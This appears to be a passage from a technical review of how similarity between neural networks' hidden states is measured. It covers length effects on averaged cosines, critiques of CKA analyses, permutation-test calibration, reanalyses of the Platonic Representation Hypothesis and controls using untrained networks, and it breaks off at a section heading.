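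In experiments on real text, length raises the cosine less than it would if tokens were independent. Liu and Shu (2026), in *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization*, cut the same 20,000 Reddit comments to their first 10, 20, 40, 80 or 150 words, which kept the writers and topics constant, and computed the mean cosine between comments at each length. With averaged hidden states from DeBERTa, a language model not trained to compare sentences, the mean rose from 0.904 at 10 words to 0.968 at 150. If the words had been independent, a cosine of 0.904 at 10 words would have implied 0.993 at 150.

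The effect also depends on the model. The cosine for BGE, an encoder trained for sentence similarity, rose from 0.452 to 0.612. For mpnet, another such encoder, it stayed between 0.125 and 0.151 with no steady trend.

In *Pooling and Semantic Shift*, Gao, Xu and colleagues (2026) separated the effect of length from the effect of varied content. They lengthened each sentence in a collection of scientific abstracts by repeating it, adding the sentences that followed it, or adding random sentences from the collection. Repeating each sentence ten times brought the embeddings only slightly closer together, while joining ten random sentences had about three times the effect. This fits the averaging account, since a repeated sentence adds few new independent values to the average.

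Gao and colleagues also prove that averaging each vector with random others reduces the mean distance between vectors. Their proof concerns dot products, where the reduction is at most (1 - s)/n, with s the average similarity and n the number of vectors. For 1,000 sentences, that is less than 0.001. The effect on cosine is large because averaging shortens the vectors, as in the formula above.

### Python proximity in code models

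Mitra and Kumar tested the length effect on four code models, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B and three versions of CodeLlama. They used 164 programming problems, each with solutions in Python, Java, JavaScript and Go. For each problem, they averaged the hidden states of each solution and computed cosines between these averages in the middle half of the layers. Their outcome measure, "Python proximity", is a non-Python solution's similarity to the Python solution minus its average similarity to the solutions in the remaining languages.

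The length ratio is the smallest token count for a problem divided by the largest. This ratio alone explained 72% of the variance in Python proximity in CodeLlama-7B, 75% in its Python-specialised version, 67% in CodeLlama-13B and 52% in Qwen. The 95% interval for Qwen, the widest of the four, ran from 36% to 67%. Adding the depth of the programs' syntax trees and the share of tokens in common raised the explained variance by at most about one percentage point.

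The effect was weaker in ordinary language. In Mistral-7B, the length ratio explained 23% of the variance in cosine between 442 English sentences and their French translations, and 33% for 428 English–German pairs.

These results are good evidence that length affects the cosine, but they do not support Mitra and Kumar's explanation that Python looks similar to everything because its solutions are short. By their own formula, shorter texts have lower cosines, so shortness should make Python look less central than it is. If Python solutions had 50 tokens and the others 100, the expected cosine in the worked example would be 0.62 for pairs that include Python and 0.71 for the other pairs. The regression is consistent with the formula, because Python proximity was highest for problems whose solutions had similar lengths in all four languages.

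The length ratio is also a poor summary of the effect. Two texts of 50 tokens have a ratio of 1 but a lower expected cosine than texts of 100 and 50 tokens. In the simulation that Mitra and Kumar describe, one text always has 100 tokens and the other has between 100 and 333. For these lengths, the formula gives a cosine of 0.71 when the ratio is 1 and 0.79 when it is 0.3, the opposite of the trend in the code data. The sum 1/m + 1/n would be a better predictor, because it determines the cosine when the noise in the averages is small.

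Their last test used CLIP, a model that embeds images and captions in the same space, to compare 400 captions of different lengths with one image of random noise. The length ratio explained 21% of the variance when they took each caption's vector from its final token, as CLIP normally does, and under 1% when they averaged over tokens. Mitra and Kumar attribute the weak effect under averaging to CLIP's low anisotropy, which they say makes S/‖μ‖² small. But low anisotropy means a small shared mean, which makes that ratio large. A very large ratio could still explain the result, because the expected cosine would then be close to zero at any length.

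### Claims about pivot languages

Mitra and Kumar criticize research suggesting that multilingual models work internally in English and that code models work through Python. They object to the claim that one language is a privileged pivot, since English and Python usually need fewer tokens than the languages compared with them. They do not dispute that a model represents different languages in similar ways.

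The objection does not apply to the two best-known studies, because neither relies on averaged cosines. *Do Llamas Work in English?* (Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues, 2024) used the logit lens, which applies a model's final output step to a hidden state from an earlier layer to show which word that state would predict. Llama-2 was given prompts whose correct next word was, for example, a single Chinese token. In the middle layers, the English version of the word was more probable than the Chinese one, and the order reversed only near the final layer. The analysis used only the last token's hidden state, so there was no average for length to affect. Wendler and colleagues acknowledge that tokenisation may matter in another way, because the middle layers seemed to favour English less where the target language had its own single-token words.

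Schut, Gal and Farquhar (2025), in *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?*, used the logit lens too. They also tried to change the topic of a model's output by adding vectors to its hidden states. Vectors derived from English worked better than vectors derived from the output language. They used cosine only to compare these steering vectors with one another.

Mitra and Kumar also name Kargaran and colleagues in connection with Python. That group's study of code models, *How Programming Concepts and Neurons Are Shared in Code Language Models* (2025), ranked Python as least aligned with the other programming languages. The criticism applies most directly to Yin and colleagues, whose definition of Python proximity Mitra and Kumar adopted.

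### Whether CKA removes the length effect

Mitra and Kumar recommend replacing the cosine of averages with CKA. Their version takes the tokens that appear in both texts, such as names, punctuation or keywords, and compares how their hidden states are arranged in each text. The table shows how much of the variance in each similarity score the length ratio explained. The outcome in this analysis is the similarity score rather than Python proximity.

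| Model and texts | Explained, cosine | Explained, CKA | Mean CKA |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama-7B, code | 76% | under 0.1% | 0.65 |
| CodeLlama-7B-Python, code | 79% | under 0.1% | 0.52 |
| CodeLlama-13B, code | 73% | 5% | 0.997 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, code | 60% | 1% | 0.91 |
| Mistral-7B, English–French | 23% | under 0.1% | 0.9997 |
| Mistral-7B, English–German | 33% | 0.6% | 0.9997 |

In CodeLlama-7B, all three predictors together explained 72% of the variance in Python proximity when it was measured with cosine, and 13% when it was measured with CKA. The standardised coefficient for length also changed sign, from +0.86 to -0.37. Mitra and Kumar conclude that Python's special position was an artefact and that the high CKA values show real similarity between languages.

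The second conclusion needs a null baseline, which they do not report, because a score can be flat across lengths when it is close to its ceiling for every pair. The sentence pairs could have as few as three tokens in common. With three tokens and an effective dimension of 50, the formula for unrelated layers gives an expected CKA of 50/53, or 0.94. With ten tokens, it still gives 0.83. The simulation has the same problem. Its texts share at most 100 positions and its vectors have 4,096 evenly used dimensions, so CKA between unrelated random vectors should average at least 0.97.

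These baselines assume that the data are centred. The paper's CKA formula has no centring step, the text does not mention one, and the paper does not link to code that could be checked. Without centring, the shared mean dominates both tables of dot products. Suppose three shared tokens have hidden states of length 1. In one text, their cosines are 0.95 for the first and second tokens, 0.90 for the first and third, and 0.85 for the second and third. In the other text, the 0.95 and 0.85 are swapped. The uncentred score is 0.997, even though the order of the cosines is reversed. The centred score is 0.50, which is below the average of 0.75 over all ways of matching the three tokens.

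Mitra and Kumar also report the RV coefficient, which should equal linear CKA when both use the same centred data. Yet length had a coefficient of +0.51 for the RV coefficient and -0.37 for CKA. The two calculations must have differed in centring, in the tokens they used or in some other step, so the change of sign may come from that difference and not from removing a length effect.

Mitra and Kumar also overstate what CKA ignores. Most invertible linear transformations change CKA, but they write that none do. They also count a shift along μ as one of these transformations, although a shift is not linear and only centring removes it. They contradict their earlier claim in their limitations section, where they write that linear CKA is not invariant to shifts.

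Even centred CKA depends on length if longer texts share more tokens, because its baseline falls as the number of shared tokens grows. The debiased estimator would largely correct this, but it divides by n - 3, so it needs at least four shared tokens. Until someone repeats the analysis with that estimator and with mismatched texts as a control, the CKA values do not show how similar the languages are. The effect of length on cosine follows from the derivation without relying on these values, and the truncated Reddit comments confirm it for some models.

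### Word frequency

Cosine similarity also varies with how often a word appears in the training data. *Problems With Evaluation of Word Embeddings Using Word Similarity Tasks*, a 2016 paper on models that give each word one fixed vector, reports that words of similar frequency lie closer together than their meanings warrant.

By contrast, Zhou, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2022) found in *Problems with Cosine as a Measure of Embedding Similarity* that in BERT, whose vectors depend on context, the cosine between a word's vectors in two sentences was lower for more frequent words. They used about 5,400 pairs of sentences that share a word, with expert labels for whether the word has the same meaning in both. Frequency explained 13% of the variance in cosine among pairs with the same meaning and 14% among pairs with different meanings. The relation remained after they controlled for the word's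 number of senses, its part of speech and whether its form was identical in both sentences.

This made cosine least reliable for common words. In the most frequent tenth of the examples, experts judged that 54% of the pairs had the same meaning, but only 25% exceeded the cosine threshold that worked best overall.

Zhou and colleagues suggest that frequent words have more varied vectors. They took ten occurrences each of 39,621 words and measured the radius of the smallest sphere that would hold each word's vectors. The radius had a correlation of 0.62 with the logarithm of the word's frequency. More varied vectors would lower the cosine as short texts do, because noise makes up more of each vector.

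A simple correction, adding frequency to a model that predicted human similarity ratings, raised the explained variance on a second dataset only from 44.3% to 44.6%. Later researchers corrected the bias on the first dataset by adjusting the vectors' lengths according to frequency. Parupudi cites other work that links BERT's outlier dimensions to token frequency, so removing rogue dimensions may also remove part of the frequency effect.

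### Controls for length

The most direct way to control for length is to compare only texts of similar length. In *Rethinking Pivot Programming Languages in Code Language Models*, Diera, Galke Poech and Tichy studied solutions to the same problems in 11 programming languages. Mean solution length ranged from about 280 characters in Python to 1,700 in Rust. Before they matched the texts by length, a language's similarity to English problem descriptions closely tracked its mean solution length in some layers, with a rank correlation of up to 0.96 in Qwen2.5-Coder.

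Keeping only solutions of 200 to 800 characters cut the ratio between the longest and shortest mean lengths from 6.1 to 1.6. With this filter and the mean hidden state subtracted, no programming language was consistently central. Ruby, Kotlin, Python and JavaScript were closest to English in all three models tested, so length probably doesn't fully explain Python's closeness to English.

Matching solutions by length kept only 23% of the Rust solutions. These were unusually short for Rust, while the Python solutions it kept were unusually long for Python. The results therefore describe solutions of comparable length, which are not typical of every language.

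Regression on length keeps all the data but relies on correctly specifying how the cosine changes with length. It can also remove a real difference if length and content are related, for example because harder problems need longer solutions.

Liu and Shu tried several controls on an apparent shift in Reddit comments that Liu's earlier research had found. Comments by conservative users had shrunk from an average of 109 words in 2019 to 61 in 2022, and then their length stabilised. The average cosine between these comments fell as they got shorter and then levelled off, which made it seem to rise above its previous trend after ChatGPT appeared. The change among liberal users was smaller.

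To measure the role of length, Liu and Shu replaced every comment with a random one of about the same length from any group and month. These random comments reproduced 81% of the difference between the two groups. Regression on mean word count reduced the difference from 0.0089 (p = 0.021) to 0.0024 (p = 0.073). The difference was also not significant when they computed the cosine separately within five length bands and averaged the results.

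Random replacement works well for hidden states because it needs no assumption about how cosine depends on length. A study of translations could pair each English sentence with the translation of a different sentence that has the same number of tokens. If the correct pairs were more similar than these mismatched pairs, length would not explain the difference.

Another option is to subtract the bias that noise causes. Green, Hobbs and colleagues (2025) show in *Measuring Distances in High Dimensional Spaces* that the squared distance between two averages is too large by the sum of their squared standard errors. Splitting 1,000 equally noisy observations into groups of 900 and 100 makes this bias 2.8 times as large as splitting them evenly. Subtracting the squared standard errors removes all of the bias from the squared distance and most of the bias from cosine.

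The correction treats the tokens as a sample from an infinitely long text. In the worked example, the hidden states of both infinite texts would average exactly μ, so the corrected cosine between unrelated texts would be about 1 at every length. The correction therefore removes the effect of length, but the cosine still needs to be compared with a baseline for unrelated texts.

Subtracting the layer's mean should also remove the effect, because unrelated texts then have an expected cosine of about zero at any length. But when Liu and Shu subtracted the overall mean from the DeBERTa vectors, the average cosine was 0.337 at 10 words, 0.026 at 40 and 0.321 at 150. Very short and very long comments each had their own typical direction, which subtracting a single mean does not remove.

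Centring can reverse a real result. Liu and Shu reanalysed 293 short stories from a randomised experiment in which some writers had seen an idea from a language model. Those writers' stories were more alike than the stories written without help. Centring the vectors and rescaling each to length 1 made them appear less alike than the unaided stories with all three encoders. The stories written with an AI idea lay closer to the overall mean, so centring left them with short vectors, and rescaling enlarged the remaining noise. Measuring each story's squared distance from the average of the other stories in its group, without rescaling, gave the original result whether or not the vectors were centred.

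## Testing a similarity score against chance

The baselines in the previous sections mostly came from formulas that each fit one measure and rest on assumptions about the data. A permutation test needs no formula and works for any measure, because it recomputes the score on the same hidden states after shuffling how inputs are paired between the two sets. A score that is high compared with the shuffled scores is evidence that the two sets are related, but not that training made them similar, because two untrained networks can be related through the inputs they share.

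### The permutation test step by step

Let X and Y hold the hidden states of the same n inputs in two layers, with one row per input and the rows in the same order.

1. Compute the similarity score of X and Y.
2. Put the rows of Y in a random order, leave X alone and recompute the score.
3. Repeat step 2 K times, with a new random order each time.
4. Count how many shuffled scores are at least as high as the original. If there are b of them, the p-value is

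$$p=\frac{1+b}{K+1}$$

The added 1 counts the original order. If the layers are unrelated, the original order is one more random order, so its score is equally likely to take any rank among the K + 1 scores. With 200 shuffles, the chance that it ranks in the top ten is 10/201, or just under 5%. This holds for any distribution of the hidden states. Without the added 1, a score higher than every shuffled score would have a p-value of zero, which no finite number of shuffles can justify. With K = 200, the smallest possible p-value is 1/201, or about 0.005.

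Shuffling the rows leaves the set of vectors in each layer unchanged, so each layer's width, effective dimension, rogue dimensions and mean direction affect the shuffled scores as much as the original one. For RSA, this is the same as shuffling item labels in a Mantel test. For the mean cosine between exam questions and their translations, it gives the mismatched-pair baseline described earlier. As with the Mantel test, inputs that belong together, such as sentences from one document, have to be shuffled as a block.

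Gröger and colleagues repeated the procedure with 50 random seeds and recommend at least 200 shuffles. Shuffling takes little compute for CKA, RSA and neighbour overlap, because the table of similarities between inputs is computed only once and each shuffle reorders it. For linear CKA, 200 shuffles took 20 milliseconds per pair of layers on a single GTX 1080 Ti graphics card. Procrustes and canonical correlation measures are slower because they need a new matrix decomposition for every shuffle.

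### Calibrated scores

A p-value does not measure how similar two layers are, so Gröger and colleagues also rescale the score. They sort all K + 1 scores, including the original, and take the one at the 95% point as a threshold τ. With 200 shuffles, τ is the 191st of the 201 scores. For a measure with a maximum of 1, the calibrated score is

$$s_{\text{cal}}=\max\left(\frac{s-\tau}{1-\tau},\,0\right)$$

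Suppose two layers have a CKA of 0.85 and the threshold is 0.82. The score exceeds the threshold by 0.03 out of a possible 0.18, so the calibrated score is 0.17. With a threshold of 0.10, the same CKA would give a calibrated score of 0.83.

The formula resembles the rescaling that Park and colleagues applied to cosines, except that they subtracted the average score of random pairs rather than the threshold. Subtracting the threshold gives unrelated layers a score of exactly 0 at least 95% of the time, whereas subtracting the average would leave their scores scattered around 0. Gröger and colleagues also tried z-scores, which divide a score's distance from the average shuffled score by the standard deviation of the shuffled scores. The z-scores were distorted for CKA in wide layers, where the shuffled scores have a skewed distribution.

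Calibration can recover the true CKA in simple cases. In the earlier example with 1,024 items and 4,096 neurons, unrelated layers had an expected CKA of 0.80, and layers with a true CKA of 0.25 had an expected score of 0.85. In layers this wide, the threshold is barely above the average shuffled score, so the calibrated score is about (0.85 - 0.80)/(1 - 0.80), or 0.25. This agrees with simulations by Gröger and colleagues, in which calibrated CKA closely matched the debiased estimator.

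Calibrated scores from different measures are not on a common scale. For example, a score of 0.3 with a threshold of 0.1 gives a calibrated score of (0.3 - 0.1)/(1 - 0.1), or 0.22. Squaring every score leaves their order and the p-value unchanged, but the calibrated score becomes (0.09 - 0.01)/(1 - 0.01), or 0.08. A calibrated CKA of 0.2 and a calibrated neighbour overlap of 0.3 therefore do not show that two networks' hidden states are more similar in their neighbours than in their overall arrangement.

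### Simulations with unrelated and related data

Gröger and colleagues tested the method on pairs of unrelated random tables with 128 to 4,096 inputs and 128 to 2,048 neurons, using normal and heavy-tailed distributions. Raw CKA rose with the ratio of neurons to inputs, while calibrated CKA stayed at zero. The test's false-positive rate was at or below 5% in every setting.

They then gave both tables a shared signal and varied its strength. The test detected stronger signals more often. When noise made the signal undetectable, raw scores were still about 0.4 to 0.6, while calibrated scores fell to nearly zero.

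Mutual nearest-neighbour overlap (mKNN) is the average share of an input's k nearest neighbours that two networks have in common. Its baseline was much lower than CKA's. If the networks are unrelated, each of the n - 1 other inputs is equally likely to be a neighbour, so the expected overlap is k/(n - 1) regardless of width. With ten neighbours and 1,024 inputs, that is about 0.01. RSA also stayed near zero. The average canonical correlation peaked when the number of neurons was about equal to the number of inputs.

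The threshold also rose with width in real networks. Gröger and colleagues compared image models that differed only in size, always on the same 1,024 images. The CKA threshold had a correlation of 0.88 with the combined width of the two models.

### Searching for the best pair of layers

Researchers often don't know which layer of one model should resemble which layer of another, so a common approach is to compare every pair and report the highest score. Two 32-layer models have 1,024 pairs of layers. Even if the models are unrelated, about 51 of those scores would exceed each pair's 5% threshold by chance.

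The expected maximum rises with the number of pairs, M. If every chance score has mean μ and its upper tail is no heavier than that of a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, Gröger and colleagues show that

$$E[\text{maximum}]\le\mu+C\sigma\sqrt{\log M}$$

where C is a constant of at most 3. For independent, normally distributed scores, the expected maximum is about 1.0 standard deviation above the mean for four pairs, 3.2 for 1,024 pairs and 4.0 for 16,384 pairs. Neighbouring layers are usually similar, so the real increase is smaller, but deeper models still have an advantage. They also tend to be wider, which raises μ as well.

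The remedy is to repeat the same search on the shuffled data. Each shuffle applies one random order to all layers of the second model, and the maximum score over all pairs of layers is recorded. The original maximum and the K shuffled maxima are then compared using the same formulas for the p-value and the calibrated score. All layers must share one order because separate orders would destroy the resemblance between neighbouring layers and change how large the maximum gets by chance.

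Calibrating the score for each pair of layers separately and then taking the highest does not correct for the number of layers compared. Gröger and colleagues simulated unrelated models with 2 to 128 layers and eight times as many neurons as inputs. The highest calibrated score rose with the number of layers, as the highest raw score did. Only calibrating the maximum itself removed the trend.

The same rule applies to any other choice that depends on the scores. If a researcher tries five neighbourhood sizes and reports the best score, they must also try all five on each shuffle and keep the best. Choosing the layer on one set of inputs and testing it on another avoids the problem, but leaves fewer inputs for each step.

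### Testing many pairs of models

Comparing many models adds to the multiple-testing problem. With 204 pairs of unrelated models and a 5% threshold, about ten pairs would be significant by chance.

The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, which makes it unlikely that even one result is a false positive. For 204 tests, the threshold becomes 0.05/204, or 0.000245. The smallest p-value a permutation test with K shuffles can produce is 1/(K + 1), so reaching this threshold takes at least 4,079 shuffles. With 200 or 500 shuffles, no pair could pass, however similar the models were.

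The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure is less strict. It is designed to keep false positives to an average of 5% of the significant results, not to prevent them altogether. The procedure sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and finds the last one, at rank j, that is no larger than 0.05 × j/204. Every result up to that rank counts as significant. With 500 shuffles, the smallest possible p-value is 1/501, or 0.002, so at least nine pairs have to reach it before any can pass, and if all 204 pairs reach it, they all pass.

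### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

So far, researchers have mainly applied calibration to the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024. The hypothesis is that neural networks converge on a shared statistical model of reality as they become more capable. Their evidence included comparisons between the hidden states of vision models processing images and language models processing the captions. These hidden states were more similar for better language models.

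More capable models are usually wider and deeper, and both width and depth raise the highest CKA that unrelated models reach by chance. Gröger and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis with calibrated scores. They used 1,024 images with captions from Wikipedia and paired 12 language models from the BLOOM, OpenLLaMA and LLaMA families with 17 vision models from five families, giving 204 pairs. The number of neurons per layer ranged from 0.19 to 8 times the number of inputs. If those neurons varied independently, the chance CKA would be 0.16 between two of the narrowest layers and 0.89 between two of the widest.

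For each pair of models, the researchers took the highest score over all pairs of layers and compared it with the maxima from 500 shuffles. They then correlated these scores with the language models' capability ranking, before and after calibration.

| Measure | Correlation with capability, raw | Correlation with capability, calibrated |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| CKA with a Gaussian kernel | 0.83 | 0.35 |
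| Debiased CKA | 0.65 | -0.01 |
| Procrustes (48 pairs) | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| mKNN, 10 neighbours | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| mKNN, 100 neighbours | 0.79 | 0.79 |

All 204 pairs were significant at the 5% level on both kinds of measure, and most had the smallest possible p-value, so the hidden states of vision and language models are related. The dispute is about whether the relation strengthens as models improve. Neighbour overlap clearly rose with capability, but much of the apparent rise in CKA came from width and depth.

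Gröger and colleagues found the same pattern with videos. After calibration, CKA between video models and language models showed no trend with capability, while neighbour overlap showed a trend only for the two largest video models.

Under a proposed "Aristotelian" replacement for the Platonic hypothesis, networks converge on which inputs are close to each other. This claim is weaker because networks with the same overall arrangement of inputs would also have the same neighbours, but networks can share neighbours and still differ in overall arrangement.

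The evidence that neighbour overlap rises is stronger than the evidence that CKA does not rise. A correlation of 0.45 is positive, and the 204 pairs contain only 12 language models. As a rough guide, a correlation across 12 independent models must exceed 0.58 to be significant at the 5% level, so a weak upward trend in CKA remains possible. The result also depends on which vision models are included. The RV coefficient, which equals linear CKA on centred data, fell from 0.92 to 0.31 on the 48 pairs that used DINOv2 vision models.

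The drop for debiased CKA, from 0.65 to -0.01, is hard to explain. With 1,024 inputs, the standard deviation of debiased CKA for unrelated layers is about 0.0014, so even the highest score among several hundred pairs of layers should rarely exceed 0.02 by chance. Calibration should therefore lower each score by at most 0.02. This could erase the trend only if the models' debiased scores differed by little more than 0.02 before calibration.

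### Shared neighbours, spanning trees and distances

You, Jang and colleagues (2026) replied in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* that CKA and mKNN differ in two ways, and either could explain a disagreement between them. CKA covers all pairs of inputs and depends on their numerical similarities, while mKNN covers only close neighbours and depends only on which inputs they are.

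To separate them, You and colleagues built a measure that covers the whole set of inputs but ignores numerical distances. For each network, the procedure starts with the inputs unconnected and goes through the pairs from closest to farthest, linking a pair only if it joins two groups that are still separate. The result is a minimum spanning tree, which connects 1,024 inputs with 1,023 links. The score is the share of links that appear in both networks' trees. Two unrelated trees would have about two links in common, a score of 0.002.

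You et al. used the same models, the same number of Wikipedia image–caption pairs and the same calibration as the earlier study. All 204 model pairs were significant on the new measure. Tree overlap generally rose with capability and had a rank correlation of 0.968 with calibrated mKNN. You et al. conclude that convergence extends beyond local neighbourhoods to global structure.

But tree overlap is partly a local measure. When no distances tie, a minimum spanning tree always contains the link between each input and its nearest neighbour. Each link can join at most two inputs to their nearest neighbours, so with 1,024 inputs, at least 512 of the 1,023 links join nearest neighbours. Part of the close agreement with mKNN therefore follows from how the measure is defined. You et al. acknowledge that individual links can be short, but call the tree global because it connects all the inputs.

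They also tested whether networks agree on distances. They scaled the distances in each network to a common reference and gave every shared link the weight

$$w=\exp\left(-\frac{\left|\log D_X-\log D_Y\right|}{t}\right)$$

where D_X and D_Y are the link's scaled lengths in the two networks and t is the tolerance. If the lengths differ by 10%, the weight is 0.91 at a tolerance of 1, 0.39 at 0.1 and 0.00007 at 0.01.

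| Tolerance | Share of calibrated mKNN that remains | Share of calibrated tree overlap that remains |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85.6% | 83.0% |
| 0.1 | 39.2% | 34.9% |
| 0.01 | 5.8% | 5.5% |

Some decline was inevitable, because the weights can only lower a score. It is more informative that the rise in scores with capability also weakened as the tolerance shrank, for both neighbours and trees. This weakening was significant in tests across model families. Part of it may be noise, because a strict tolerance leaves few links with appreciable weight. The pattern was similar with another definition of distance and in 143 pairs of video and language models.

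At the strictest tolerance, 0.0001, the weighted score was still significant for 89.7% of pairs with neighbours and 40.2% with trees. This does not establish that the networks agree on distances, because shuffling the inputs removes most of the shared links. The original score would therefore be higher than the shuffled ones even if the distances along shared links were unrelated. A test of distances alone would keep the shared links and shuffle only their lengths.

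Gröger and colleagues had also tried to separate neighbours from distances by using CKA with a kernel so narrow that only very close inputs count as similar. After calibration, the scores were about zero, and most pairs of models showed no significant similarity. But the raw scores were near 1 for both real and shuffled pairings, which happens when each input counts as similar only to itself. Such a kernel leaves almost no information about distances to compare, so the weighted links are better evidence.

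Both studies find that better models increasingly place the same inputs close together, and that the evidence for matching distances is weaker. Because the studies use the same benchmark and nearly the same models, the second is more a reanalysis of the same evidence than an independent replication.

### Sampling bias after calibration

In their study of the centered kernel distance, Xiong and colleagues object that finding a zero point empirically does not account for biased sampling of inputs or neurons. They prefer to start from an unbiased estimator.

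The objection is correct for neurons. In the earlier example of two populations with 300 dimensions and a true CKA of 1, recording 200 neurons from each gave a debiased CKA of 0.40. Scores for shuffled pairings average 0, so calibration leaves the score near 0.40. This matters for brain recordings but not for language models when every neuron is observed.

The objection is weaker for inputs. In the example with a true CKA of 0.25, calibration removed nearly all of the bias from having too few inputs. But calibration cannot correct for unrepresentative inputs. Results from 1,024 Wikipedia captions may not hold for dialogue or code, and an unbiased estimator computed on the same captions would have the same limitation.

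Shuffling also gives no confidence interval for the similarity of related layers, because it measures how much the score varies when there is no relation between them. A confidence interval has to reflect how much the score would vary with another sample of inputs, and estimating that requires a bootstrap or a similar method.

### Similarity that comes from the inputs

The hidden states of two networks that process the same inputs can be related even if neither network has learned anything. Suppose two untrained layers each compute 1,000 random weighted sums of the same inputs. Random sums roughly preserve dot products, so inputs that start out similar stay similar in both layers. The layers are like two random samples of neurons from the same infinite population, so Chun and colleagues' formula for sampled neurons applies. If the inputs have an effective dimension of 50, the expected debiased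 CKA is 1,000/(1,000 + 50 - 1), or about 0.95. A permutation test would rightly give a highly significant result, because the hidden states are related.

Gröger and colleagues report a simulation that seems to contradict this. They passed the same random noise through unrelated random networks, and calibrated CKA stayed at zero at every width. For linear networks with 1,000 neurons, the formula gives a CKA as low as 0.01 only if the inputs vary equally in about 100,000 directions. Real images and sentences vary mostly in far fewer directions, so the simulation provides little evidence about them.

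Armenta's comparison of trained and untrained image classifiers is more direct evidence. Even its lowest debiased CKA, 0.01, would easily pass a permutation test.

Cui, Kumar and colleagues (2022) give a more extreme example in *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks*. They took a ResNet-18 image classifier trained on ImageNet and made two copies, adding strong random noise to every parameter of each. On 20 images, the first layers of the two copies had a CKA of 0.99. The original network and a version fine-tuned on similar images had a CKA of only 0.95, although they should have had more in common than the two noisy copies.

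Their correction removes the similarity that is already present in the inputs. Let K⁰ be the table of similarities between the raw inputs and K the corresponding table for a layer. They regress K on K⁰ and keep what is left over:

$$K'=K-\hat\alpha K^0$$

where α̂ is the regression coefficient. After setting any negative eigenvalues of K′ to zero and rescaling the result, they compute CKA from the corrected tables of both networks.

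Inputs alone can produce a CKA of 0.99 between two layers. Suppose each layer's centred table equals the input table plus a remainder one-tenth as large, and the remainders are unrelated to the inputs and to each other. The CKA between the layers is then 1/1.01, or 0.99. Subtracting the input table from each leaves only the unrelated remainders, so nearly all of the similarity disappears.

The regression correction lowered the CKA of the two randomised networks from 0.99 to 0.43 and that of the trained pair from 0.95 to 0.72, so the trained pair now scored higher, as expected. The remaining 0.43 may not reflect any further similarity. With only 20 images, CKA without a bias correction is well above zero even for unrelated tables, and the regression does not remove that bias.

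Cui and colleagues also tested how often each measure could tell trained networks from random ones. They computed the similarity of every pair among 50 randomised networks, then compared 50 networks trained on small photographs (the CIFAR-10 dataset) with the ImageNet network. A trained pair counted as detected if its score was above the 95% range of the random pairs. In the fourth of eight blocks of layers, the corrected score detected every trained pair, while ordinary CKA detected none or 28%, depending on how the random networks were made. In the last four blocks, neither version detected more than 4%. Cui and colleagues suggest that the deeper layers really differ, because the two datasets contain different classes of objects.

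The correction also changed a result for language models. Cui and colleagues fine-tuned XLM-RoBERTa, a multilingual model, separately on English, Spanish, Polish and Russian. They expected a model to stay closer to its original state when its language was more like English. They judged each language's similarity to English by how hard it was for a classifier to tell the two languages apart. The rank correlation between language similarity and CKA was -0.36 before the correction and 0.92 after it. With only four languages, the result is suggestive at best.

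The correction can remove too little because it assumes a linear relation between the two tables, which may not hold in deep layers. It can also remove too much, because some input similarity is useful for the network's task. If two photographs of the same dog have similar pixels, a good classifier should treat them as similar, but the regression attributes that similarity to the inputs and removes it.

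### Untrained networks as a control

Another approach is to compute the score for untrained networks. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends this as a general check for interpretability methods. The title refers to a 2009 demonstration in which a standard analysis of brain scans found responses to human emotions in a dead salmon. The paper's equivalent is the random BERT described earlier, whose correlations with the sentiment of 300 film reviews would not remain significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

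A larger experiment in the paper has a flaw that this kind of correction cannot fix. The experiment used simple classifiers to predict sentiment from BERT's hidden states for 1,000 sentences, then repeated this on 100 copies of BERT with randomized weights. Every layer of the trained model did much better than guessing, but none did significantly better than the random copies, though the gap widened in the later layers. Much of the information about sentiment is in the words themselves and survives random processing, so doing better than guessing is not evidence that BERT learned to compute sentiment.

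The outcome depends on the task. For predicting parts of speech, only BERT's middle layers were significantly better than the random copies. For predicting the location of named places, the paper used Pythia-160M, a small language model, and randomised everything except the token embeddings. The embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variance in coordinates, and random layers reduced this to about 38% by the end of the network. The trained model's final layers explained clearly more than the random ones, so it had learned something about geography beyond what its embeddings contained.

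These experiments concern classifiers, but the same test works for similarity scores. It compares the trained pair's score with the scores of B pairs of untrained networks that have the same architectures and receive the same inputs. The p-value is (1 + b)/(B + 1), where b is the number of untrained pairs that score at least as high as the trained one. With 20 pairs, the lowest possible p-value is about 0.048. Each pair needs its own two networks, because pairs that share a network are not independent.

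Trained networks can fail this test even if training gave them something in common. In the study by Usama and Chang, untrained language models had a higher mean CKA than trained ones. Untrained models preserve similarities in wording between inputs, and training may have replaced these with similarities that differ more from model to model. The untrained control is therefore more informative after a correction for input similarity, which is how Cui and colleagues used it.

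### Matching the control to the claim

The paper on dead salmons stresses that different controls suit different questions and that researchers should report which one they used. For similarity scores, the main options are these:

| Control | Question it can settle |
|---|---|
| Shuffle the pairing of inputs | Are the two sets of hidden states related at all? |
| Shuffle, then repeat the search over layers | Does any layer of one model match a layer of the other better than chance? |
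| Shuffle only within groups, such as topic or length | Is there a relation beyond what the groups explain? |
| Regress out input similarity | Do the layers agree on more than a linear effect of the inputs? |
| Untrained networks with the same architecture | Are trained networks more similar than architecture and inputs alone would make them? |
| Random weights in some layers only | Does the similarity depend on what those layers learned? |
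| Partly trained versions of the same model | Did the similarity appear early or late in training? |

Randomly rotating the hidden states, a control from the paper, can be a useful check for methods that interpret individual neurons. It cannot test a CKA score against chance, because every rotated copy would get the same score as the original.

For the 204 vision–language pairs, shuffling showed that images and captions produce related hidden states. An untrained control would measure how much of this similarity arises without training. Even untrained vision and language models could agree to some extent on which inputs are neighbours, because photographs of maps may resemble one another in their pixels and their captions may share words such as "map" and "district". Subtracting that agreement would leave the part that depends on training.

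## How often studies report significance tests

Nobody appears to have counted how many interpretability papers, or papers that compare hidden states, report a significance test. In neighbouring fields, the share ranges from 3% to 55% of papers, depending on the venue and on what the reviewers counted. These figures are only indirect evidence about similarity scores, because most of the surveyed papers claim that one model performs better than another.

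### Audits of interpretability research

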